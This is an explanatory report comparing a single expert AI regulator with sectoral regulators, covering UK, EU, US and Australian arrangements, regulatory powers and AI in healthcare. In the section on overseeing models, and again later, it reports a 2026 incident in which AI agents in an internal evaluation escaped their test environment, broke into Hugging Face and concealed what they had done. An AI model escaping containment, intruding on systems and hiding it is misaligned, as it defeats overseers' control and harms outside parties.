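# One expert AI regulator or many sectoral regulators: the arguments and the evidence

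## What AI oversight involves and who does it now

AI oversight is the work public authorities do to check AI systems and the companies behind them, and to act when those systems cause harm. Most countries started with their existing regulators, such as those for communications, medicines or personal data, which applied existing law to AI products in their fields. Since 2023 several governments have also set up institutes that test AI systems. The European Union has gone further and given an office inside the European Commission legal powers over the companies that build the most capable models. Governments still disagree about whether AI needs a specialist authority and, if so, how much of AI it should cover.

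The UK has stayed close to the older pattern. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have a remit touching AI, meaning that the law gives them authority over matters that involve it. None of them is dedicated to AI. Some are sectoral regulators, which oversee one industry or activity, such as Ofcom, which oversees communications. Others are whole-economy regulators, which oversee one kind of issue in every industry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the law on personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the law on discrimination.

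### From the developer to the user

Suppose a small company sells a chatbot for people with anxiety. The company probably did not build the underlying language model, which a developer trained at great expense. As the deployer, it pays for access to the model, adds its own instructions and branding, and offers the result to the public. An authority could step in at several points in this process.

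The first stage to oversee is training, when the developer feeds the model a vast quantity of text and images. Much of this material contains personal data, so a data protection authority such as the ICO already has grounds to ask questions. William Malcolm of the ICO told a February 2026 hearing of the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that his office's remit runs from model training to phone apps (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Copyright law also applies to training, but the owners of the copied works usually have to sue for themselves. The outcome can depend on where the training happened. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

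The developer then tests the finished model and often uses it internally before releasing it. An authority that examines the model at this stage can still ask for changes. Changes requested after release may come too late, because some developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which lets anyone run a copy that nobody can recall.

Once the deployer builds its chatbot for a particular purpose, more specific law applies. If the company claims that the chatbot treats anxiety, the rules on medical devices may apply. If the chatbot serves disabled customers worse than others, the Equality Act applies. Ofcom's role is less clear, because the Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content with one another, search services and providers of pornography, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time may be none of these. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom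 told the February hearing that chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within the online safety remit.

Contracts matter here as much as statutes because they can shift legal liability. In its final report that September, also titled *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less money and are worse placed to spot a risk. An authority with powers over only the deployer may then punish a company for a fault it could not see or fix.

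The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that came into force in August 2024, splits some duties between developers and deployers. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains how this works for the transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must design a chatbot so that it tells people they are talking to a machine. The deployer must inform the people its system affects. For example, a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements has to put up a sign.

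The user comes last, and by then an authority is usually dealing with harm that has already happened. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He had no obvious way to complain except by going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support.

### The powers a regulator may hold

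An authority's powers at each of these points depend on its statute. The main powers are listed below, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

1. To demand information. The ICO is gaining powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
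2. To test a system. Documents show what a company knows or chooses to write down, and testing can turn up what it missed. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and to insist on access for that purpose.
3. To require prior approval, so that a company may not release a product until the regulator has agreed. Medicines regulators work this way. Asked whether they could do the same for a new AI product, the EHRC and the ICO both told the February hearing that they could not. Organisations must consult the ICO on high-risk processing of personal data, but the ICO has no veto.
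4. To fine. For developers of general-purpose models the EU's ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.
5. To order a stop. The AI Office can restrict a model's access to the European market. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act, a power that it had not yet tried in February 2026.

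A regulator has at least some of these powers in law, but few have all of them. A coordinating body helps regulators share information and act consistently, and need not have any powers of its own. One example is the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary forum of four regulators. A technical adviser tests AI systems and reports what it finds, but cannot order a company to do anything.

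Testing that depends on a developer's consent can look the same as testing backed by a legal right until the developer refuses. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a technical adviser with a strong reputation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release. Nor does it guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or act when the institute's assessment is worse than the company's own.

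### Overseeing models and overseeing uses

AI oversight involves two jobs that need different skills, though people often confuse them. Overseeing models means examining a general-purpose system itself, regardless of what products others may build on it. Overseeing uses means examining what an organisation does to people with an AI system in a particular setting.

An incident in July 2026 falls under the first job. During an internal evaluation, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, adds that the agents took steps to conceal what they had done. No deployed product or customer was involved, so a regulator of banks or broadcasters would have had nothing to regulate. That September, the committee chair Chi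 Onwurah had to ask the AI minister by letter what reporting requirements existed for such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The EU did no better at the time. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

Child benefit provides an example of the second job. HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, used AI to look for parents who had left the country and were still claiming. Stephenson told the human rights committee that in 63% of the cases the parents had not left permanently. Some had come home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland into Northern Ireland, where the travel data did not show their return, and others had never taken the flight. The errors came from the records and how officials acted on them, so a laboratory could have tested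 the underlying software for months without finding the problem.

Some products raise both kinds of problem at once. A Home Office report of November 2025 found that the facial recognition algorithm on the police national database produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%, a defect in the system of the kind testing is good at finding. Stephenson added that police in London have used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. Even a perfectly accurate algorithm would not change that, because police decide where to put the cameras.

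Because the jobs differ, a government can give them to different bodies. "A single AI regulator" may therefore mean one authority over all AI, or one over only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* leans towards such a split. It praises the sector-by-sector approach as adaptable and grounded in context, but suggests that frontier models may need a more centralised one.

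### Who does what at the end of 2026

| | Frontier models | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | UK AISI tests them by agreement with developers; no dedicated regulator | Existing regulators, including Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC |
| Australia | The Australian AI Safety Institute, a technical adviser | Existing regulators, including the eSafety Commissioner for online safety |
| EU | The AI Office, with powers to inspect, fine and restrict | National authorities, mostly existing regulators |
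| United States | Federal assessment before release, under an unpublished voluntary framework | Existing federal agencies and the states |

The EU has moved faster on overseeing AI models than on overseeing their uses. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products against the AI Act and can have them corrected or withdrawn. According to Króliński's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (2026), only nine of the 27 had officially done so by early 2026. Most are sharing the work among existing regulators (France plans to involve 14), while Poland is building a single new body. The delay has mattered less than it might have because the EU has also postponed the rules that will take up most of these authorities' time. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December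 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other law already regulates.

In the United States, government testing of frontier AI models is formally voluntary but less so in practice. A presidential order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the result as licensing in all but name. Congress may replace this arrangement with firmer rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills, each of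 which would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before any release.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the government has not introduced a bill to do so. It did take powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly aimed at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by mid-October. In September, a government spokesperson conceded that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

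Since then the government has acted through a cyber security bill that was already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported, and an amendment followed on 19 October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, reads the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If that reading is right and the clause passes, the UK would gain the first two powers on the list above without creating an AI regulator. A wider law looks unlikely for now. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds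 says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

### Three positions

Supporters of a single AI regulator argue that AI poses the same technical problems wherever it is used, and that one expert authority with its own legal powers should deal with them. Defenders of the existing regulators reply that harm depends on the setting, so the authorities that already understand hospitals or banks should judge the AI used there. A third group would keep those regulators in charge and support them with a shared technical adviser or a coordinating body.

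The disagreement is largely about four practical issues: expertise, jurisdictional gaps, enforcement and coordination. The expertise question is whether a government's few AI specialists do more good in one place or spread across many regulators. Jurisdictional gaps are harms or companies that no regulator has the remit to cover or the power to reach in practice. The enforcement question is who can make a large foreign company change what it does. The coordination question is whether a dozen or more regulators can deal with the same product without contradicting one another or each leaving it to the rest.

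## The case for a single expert AI regulator

People who want a single AI regulator disagree about whether it should cover all AI or only frontier models. Both groups complain that existing regulators mostly deal with AI after a company has put it to use. But they rely on different evidence, and an objection that seriously weakens one proposal may barely affect the other.

### One authority over all AI

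The Joint Committee on Human Rights has made the fullest British case for the broad version. Its twelve members come from both Houses of Parliament and include Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat politicians. The committee launched its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and received over 70 written submissions before publishing its report on 14 September 2026.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK laws apply to AI mainly at deployment. Regulators lack the power to test a system before release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), the statement that accompanied the committee's report.

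The committee also considered what happens to people harmed by AI systems. They often do not know that AI affected them, and the system may be too opaque to show why it produced a given result. Those who do find out face many regulators, each responsible for part of the problem. In one of the committee's examples, software flags a worker for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The ICO could examine how the employer handled the worker's data, and the EHRC could examine whether the software treats some groups worse than others, but neither is responsible for assessing whether the software works well.

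The committee wants a new AI Bill that sorts systems by risk, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). Low-risk uses, such as planning a party or shopping, would face light duties. A system posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy it. The bill would ban some practices outright, such as emotional inference (using software to guess people's feelings) and developing very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. Parliament would write broad principles into the statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to change.

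Much would depend on who decides whether a system is high-risk. If companies classify their own products, some will find reasons to put them in a lower tier. If the regulator does it, officials will have to review a vast number of harmless products to find the dangerous ones.

The committee proposes a single independent statutory body to run this scheme. It would issue codes of practice, set transparency requirements, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing, and it could take systems off the market. It would also be the central place to raise concerns about AI, so the flagged worker would at least know where to start. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should "set policy, monitor performance" and have the power to enforce.

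The new body's relationship with existing regulators is the most delicate part of the plan. The committee complained that nobody coordinates them, and a central point of contact makes sense only if there are other bodies to pass cases to. That suggests Ofcom, the ICO and the rest would keep their roles. But if the new authority wrote a code on AI in hiring, it would be regulating an area the ICO and the EHRC already cover, and the bill would have to specify which rules take precedence.

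Ministers have not said what they think of any of this, though their formal reply was due by 14 November. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, ten campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister that no response had appeared. The closest ministers have come to an answer so far is the business secretary's remark to the BBC that the country could lose access to the newest models if it passed an AI law.

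Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, had made its own proposal eleven days before the committee reported. It concentrates on AI in the public sector and rests on a different argument, that the government has reasons not to examine too closely the AI it buys. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the group, counts over 1,500 government AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. Ministers have also formed partnerships with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Palantir to attract their investment. Mackenzie-Gray Scott therefore wants an oversight authority that is independent of both government and industry, and accountable to Parliament.

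The authority could block deployments, require audits and oversee procurement, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). It would also oversee what the paper calls use-case authorisation, which ties each system to a stated purpose. A council that had bought software to spot benefit fraud could not use it for school admissions without a fresh assessment. Approvals for high-risk systems would expire and have to be justified again. MPs from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens backed the paper. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* also argues for a standing authority on the grounds that a court ruling against one system cannot fix faults that run through the technology.

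The best evidence for covering all AI comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. In July 2023, before either proposal, it examined which regulators would apply the government's AI principles. According to Computer Weekly, the institute found no comprehensive monitoring of recruitment and employment, an uneven network of regulators in education and policing, and no direct regulation of many central government activities. Existing regulators can oversee AI only in the areas they cover, so an authority over all AI would fill these gaps from its first day.

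Supporters also cite opinion polls. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes quotes an Ada Lovelace Institute figure of 89% in favour of an independent AI regulator. This is weak evidence for a single regulator, because Ofcom and the ICO are also independent, and a respondent can want independence without having a view on whether one body or many should provide it.

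Although the EU already has a central authority in its AI Office, Pavlidis (2025) argues in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* for a stronger EU-level agency, which he expects to make policy more coherent and risk assessment more capable.

### One authority over frontier models only

The narrower version of the case responds to a gap in the UK's strategy. In 2022 the government told existing regulators to govern the use of AI with a light touch, and chose not to regulate the technology itself. After ChatGPT appeared late that year, the UK held a summit and set up an institute, but still left the development of frontier models without rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes closing that gap with a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development.

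A rules-based law might name the tests that every model must pass, and those tests could be useless within a year or two. Under a principles-based law, Parliament would impose a general duty, such as keeping the risk of serious harm as low as is reasonable, and the regulator would decide what currently counts as meeting it. The regulator could then change its requirements without a new Act. But companies would have less certainty, and much would depend on the regulator's judgement. This version of the case relies heavily on expertise because the regulator's staff would have to argue with a developer's own scientists and sometimes win.

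Ritchie and his colleagues recommend updating the legal frameworks for discrimination, copyright and AI agents, rather than having the new regulator take over everything else. They also admit that the UK has limited leverage abroad, since it has neither the American government's direct influence over AI companies nor the EU's power to shape markets.

ControlAI, a campaign group, would avoid building a new regulator by turning UK AISI into an independent one, with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute would also make UK AISI independent, but wants it to remain a technical body that develops tests and supports outside assessors, and never to become a regulator.

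The most discussed American proposal came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template.

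Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards institute. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank), they and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but they worry about the terms. At present a company grants access to its models at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The three propose that developers commit money and access together for several years, including access to models that a company uses internally and has not released.

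They would also split the work. One group, paid entirely from outside the industry, would define what counts as safe. Developers could pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests, and they suggest pairing RAND, for its security expertise, with a civil rights group. The design is careful, but it needs several organisations to do what Hassabis would give to one.

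### The argument from medicines

Supporters of both versions often compare AI with medicines. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, put the comparison to three regulators at the hearing in February (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said drug companies are big businesses that employ many people and do enormous good, but can also do a lot of damage. "We would not dream" of going without a medicines regulator, she said, even though other laws already protect patients' privacy and human rights.

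1. A new medicine may help or harm a great many people, and the company that makes it has a commercial interest in selling it soon.
2. Patients cannot judge a medicine by looking at it. They need someone to judge it for them.
3. The company knows how it made the product and can afford to run trials. The law therefore makes the company prove its case, and does not wait for patients to prove harm.
4. Judging trials takes specialists, who are too scarce for every hospital to employ its own, so one authority employs them for everybody.
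5. By the time anyone connects an injury to a medicine, thousands of people may have taken it. The authority therefore sees the evidence first, and nobody may sell the medicine until it agrees.

Each step seems to carry over to AI. A deployer cannot inspect a language model, just as a patient cannot inspect a tablet. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a YouGov survey in which 87% of respondents would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

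The comparison with drugs works well for AI with a definite purpose. A trial can measure how often software finds the tumours on a scan, or how often a facial recognition system makes false matches. The comparison also works for a frontier model if the question is narrow enough, such as whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen. In one respect the case for checking AI before release is even stronger, because a developer cannot recall published model weights the way a drug company can recall a bad batch.

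Licensing of the kind used for medicines works much less well for a general-purpose model taken as a whole. A regulator licenses a medicine to treat a stated condition at a stated dose, and the trials test that claim. A language model has no such claim to test, since the same model writes wedding speeches, drafts contracts and talks to anxious teenagers. Doctors may, on their own responsibility, prescribe a medicine for a condition outside its licence, but this is the exception, whereas nearly all use of a general-purpose model is of that kind. The regulator can approve the model without knowing its uses, or it can try to approve each use separately, which it could never finish doing.

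Andrew Breeze of Ofcom made a similar point in reply to Chakrabarti, asking whether AI was more like pharmaceuticals or a general-purpose technology like electricity, which governments regulate through the sectors where its effects are strongest. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC added that AI "is not one thing", and ranges from specific tools like live facial recognition to models like ChatGPT.

Developers may also update an AI model many times within months, while a medicine's chemistry stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that certifying one model on one day is of little use. They would have the regulator certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. They would also have it describe its own early evaluations as provisional, because the science of testing frontier models is immature. By contrast, medicines regulators can rely on trial methods that took decades to settle.

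AI systems can also be dangerous before they are sold. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal evaluation. A regulator that checked systems only at release would not have covered that evaluation, so a frontier regulator would need powers over training and internal use. A medicines licence has no equivalent, although laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens do work under their own rules.

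Medicine does not have a single regulator, either. In England one body licenses drugs, another oversees doctors and a third inspects hospitals, because a good drug can still do harm if it is used carelessly. The child benefit errors at HM Revenue and Customs also came from careless use. The comparison with medicine therefore supports an expert gatekeeper for frontier models and a limited list of high-risk products, with other regulators overseeing the people who use them, but it gives little support to a single authority over all AI.

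### Objections and replies

A regulator that always deals with the same few companies may come to adopt their views or depend on them. Economists call this capture, and it can happen through money, staff or access. Nguyen and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies, whose income came from the companies they rated and whose reputation suffered badly in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public governors a majority over industry representatives, but critics worry that the public governors also acquire conflicts of interest over time.

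Public funding addresses a regulator's need for money, and a legal right to inspect addresses its need for access, but staffing is harder. Most people who can test a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and those companies can outbid any government. Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' training in return for public service, and setting rules on conflicts of interest, so that people make a career of evaluation rather than moving on to jobs at developers. In the meantime, they would have developers lend technical staff to build the testing tools, which would bring back a little of the dependence on developers. Sectoral regulators can also be captured, since a regulator with no AI specialists has to believe what a company tells it. But a company would have to do more work to win over thirteen regulators than to win over one.

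Concentrating oversight in a single authority has other drawbacks. If that authority has a weak leader, a hostile minister or a decade of poor funding, all AI oversight suffers at once. Even a statutory body such as the EHRC can be weakened this way. Stephenson told the committee that its budget was £17.1 million in 2012 and had stayed there ever since, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. Security is another concern, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a frontier regulator with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

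The usual reply is that a new regulator need not take powers away from existing ones, so the country would be no worse off if it failed. This is convincing for frontier models, because the UK has no regulator for a new one to displace. It is less convincing for a regulator covering all AI, because overstretched regulators of schools or employers would have a strong reason to stop working on AI and refer their cases to it.

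In a Lords debate in June, the Conservative former minister Lord Harper rejected a single AI regulator and argued that existing regulators should adopt common principles and weigh them against their duties on growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). People who share his view fear that a central body would understand AI models but know very little about hospital wards or trading floors. Breeze pointed to a compromise when he told Chakrabarti that Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Some supporters of a central authority already propose that it work with sector regulators. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* calls for a statutory body with strong regulatory authority that would also convene the sector regulators and fill the gaps between them. Holmes's AI (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and identify gaps.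 Delegating more would help a central body retain sector knowledge, but it would also make the body harder to distinguish from a coordinator.

A single AI regulator would also take time to set up. In April 2019 the UK government proposed a new regulator for online harms, then decided to give the powers to Ofcom instead, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Even with an existing regulator, the Online Safety Act did not become law until October 2023, and most of those four-plus years were spent agreeing and passing it. New regulatory powers over AI, including the power to stop a release, which the Commons business committee found missing in November, would also have to wait for Parliament. A new authority would need further time to hire staff and become established. ControlAI's plan would shorten that stage, since UK AISI already exists and already tests models.

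The oldest objection to a single AI regulator is that it would duplicate the work of existing ones. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* reports that a 2020 review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, concluded that a new AI regulator "would inevitably overlap with existing regulatory bodies". Most contributors to the review had called the idea impractical. But the committee also doubted that regulators could cope with AI without guidance from a central body.

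A new authority that covered only frontier models would overlap little with existing regulators, because little existing law apart from data protection law deals with how a developer trains and tests a model. If it covered all AI, overlap would be unavoidable. A company that used AI to sift job applications, for example, would answer to the new authority as well as to the ICO and the EHRC. Supporters can fairly reply that existing regulators already overlap, and the government conceded in its 2021 AI strategy that relying on them risked contradictory approaches and unnecessary burdens. A new authority would reduce the overlap only if its statute gave it the final say in disputes. Otherwise it would add a fourteenth regulator to the thirteen in the UK whose remits already touch AI.

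## The case for leaving oversight with existing regulators

Britain's sectoral model dates from the March 2023 government white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers rejected a new AI regulator, arguing that it would confuse companies and conflict with the work of regulators that already knew their fields. Instead, they asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get it put right. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but no government has done so.

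In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life warned that a new AI regulator would overlap with existing ones, and it recommended that those regulators adapt to AI with advice from an assurance body. The committee had no regulatory role of its own to protect, which makes its finding more persuasive than a regulator's would be. But it was writing before ChatGPT, when public bodies mostly bought software built for one job, so its finding is weaker evidence about models that do many jobs.

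Labour criticised the approach in opposition but has largely kept it in government. Much of the financial industry supports it too. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, backed regulation through guidance and outcomes, "led by existing authorities", in its *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence* (2025). In the CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services*, the policy director of a professional body for financial advisers went further, arguing that good governance could deal with the risks without any AI-specific regulation. Companies have an obvious interest in keeping supervisors they know, so their support shows little more than that the model is convenient for them.

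Australia has taken a similar position. In 2024 its government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and on whether to introduce them through existing laws, a framework law or a new AI Act. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing law. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk, leaves regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with ministers adding targeted laws where they find a need. The government relied partly on a Treasury review of consumer law, which found that buyers of AI products have the same protections as buyers of other products. Regulators are to report gaps in the law to the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which will study AI models and advise regulators.

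### Why the setting matters

The 2023 white paper argued that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. The software may be almost identical, but a mistake in the shop sends someone the wrong jumper, while a mistake in diagnosis can harm a patient. A single set of rules would be either too strict for the shop or too weak to protect patients. Setting suitable rules requires an understanding of these different risks, which the clinical regulator already has.

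Knowledge of a field also affects which harms people notice. Australia's eSafety Commissioner gave an example in its October 2024 consultation response, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The government had drafted general principles for deciding which AI systems were high-risk. As eSafety read them, "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, seemed to fall under harm to the wider economy and society. The regulator, which handles complaints from the people in such pictures, wanted the government to treat the services as a serious risk to individuals. It also thought the phrase "physical or mental" safety was too narrow to cover an abuser who uses AI to control a partner.

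Supporters also argue that existing law already applies to AI. Data protection, equality and online safety laws are mostly technology-neutral, meaning they forbid an outcome or impose a duty whatever tool a company uses. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that a company has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or linear regression, a statistical method more than a century old. In Australia, eSafety's complaints schemes treat a synthetic intimate image the same way as a real one, so victims of the first AI-made images did not have to wait for a new statute.

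eSafety doubted that a law written for one technology could keep up. If AI needs its own regime, the next technology may need one too. It also warned against marking off AI in a way that breaks up a regulator's remit. Suppose a man sends a woman a faked picture of herself. If one authority handled AI fakes and another handled those made by hand, she would have to work out how he had made it before she knew where to complain.

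Regulators applying technology-neutral law to AI still face difficult questions. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February that data protection principles had "stood the test of time", but he gave two examples where AI makes them hard to apply. People can ask an organisation to delete their data, yet deleting it from a trained model may be impossible, so the ICO has to decide whether filtering the model's answers is enough. The law also tells organisations to use as little personal data as possible, although a model trained on too little may be more biased. Both questions are about the purpose of data protection, and moving them to an AI regulator would not make them easier.

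### Two authorities for one act

Companies and regulators both object to making a business answer to two authorities for the same conduct. Since March 2024, an Australian industry code has required search engines to stop their AI features from returning child sexual abuse material and to make clear when a user is dealing with AI. The online safety regulator, eSafety, can require a company to report on its compliance. eSafety matched these duties to five of the government's ten proposed AI guardrails. If a standalone AI regulator had enforced the guardrails, a search company would have had to explain the same feature to two authorities, which might have disagreed about whether the feature was good enough.

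Existing regulators have overlapping remits, but they usually look at different wrongs. When a bank uses AI to turn down loan applicants, the financial regulator examines how the bank treats its customers and the ICO examines what it does with their data. Because using AI is not a wrong in itself, a regulator covering all AI would spend much of its time judging unfair lending, discrimination or dangerous products, which other authorities already judge. This is the best argument against giving a single regulator such a broad remit.

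eSafety was defending its own territory, of course, and a regulator will rarely tell a government that it should lose powers. It was not asking to be left alone, however. With the Australian competition, media and privacy regulators, it supported in principle a framework law that would set common definitions and make the guardrails binding. Each expert regulator would then enforce them in its own field. It also wanted more technical skill inside regulators, fewer barriers to sharing information and a way to send complaints to the right office. The National AI Plan kept enforcement where eSafety wanted it but did not adopt the framework law.

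### The general-purpose technology argument

Andrew Breeze compared AI with electricity when Baroness Chakrabarti asked him about medicines. The risks of a general-purpose technology come mostly from how people use it, so if AI is one, the sectoral model follows. If "this time is different", as he put it, something closer to medicines regulation may be needed. Breeze did not say which he believed.

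Narayan told the committee that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet" than to medicine, and that regulators should mostly check after release whether companies have obeyed the law. He added that UK AISI studies the largest models before release, so the British approach does not rely entirely on fixing problems afterwards.

The comparison with electricity gives the sectoral model less support than it seems to. Other bodies deal with faulty kettles and bad wiring, but Britain also has a regulator, Ofgem, that licenses the companies generating and supplying the power. A general-purpose technology can have sectoral regulators for its uses and a specialist regulator for the companies that provide it. The argument also does little to address dangers that do not depend on a sector, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

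Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC told the committee that the government should first fund existing regulators properly and pay for them to work together. She thought that AI was well regulated in healthcare but much less so in social security, where extra regulation or support might be necessary. All three witnesses described the question of an AI-specific body as open, though as serving regulators they may have been reluctant to argue against one in front of MPs who had made their interest in it clear.

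### Healthcare

The sectoral model should work in healthcare if it works anywhere, because the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) already regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body of doctors, regulators and technologists, to advise on AI. The commission's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) followed a year later.

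The commission concluded that the current rules suit products that stay the same. AI products change quickly, perform differently from one hospital to the next, and depend on the data and staff around them. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a model needs regular updates to stay safe, and the current framework makes this difficult. A rule meant to protect patients can therefore keep an older, worse version in use.

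The main proposal in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new product would go first to healthcare providers that can show they are ready for it, under close supervision and with tight limits on what it does. The manufacturer would collect evidence from real patients' care, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation if the evidence was good. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use. The commission also wants fines for manufacturers that break the rules, a public way to look up safety problems with a device, and contracts that state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls.

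This avoids the main weakness of a one-off licence, and it depends on sector knowledge at nearly every step. Somebody has to judge which hospitals are ready, what counts as a good result for patients and whether a tired doctor will really check what the software suggests. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, said in its comment on the report that the practices that develop on wards will affect how staff use AI, and that regulation can only partly shape that use.

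The commission still saw problems with the existing system. Manufacturers themselves place many AI products in Class I, the lowest risk category, so there is little information about the dangers. In research the MHRA published earlier in the year, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Under recent MHRA guidance, software intended only to transcribe a consultation, summarise it or draft a letter for a clinician to review is not a medical device, so the medical device rules do not cover it. Yet a summary that leaves out an allergy could do serious harm.

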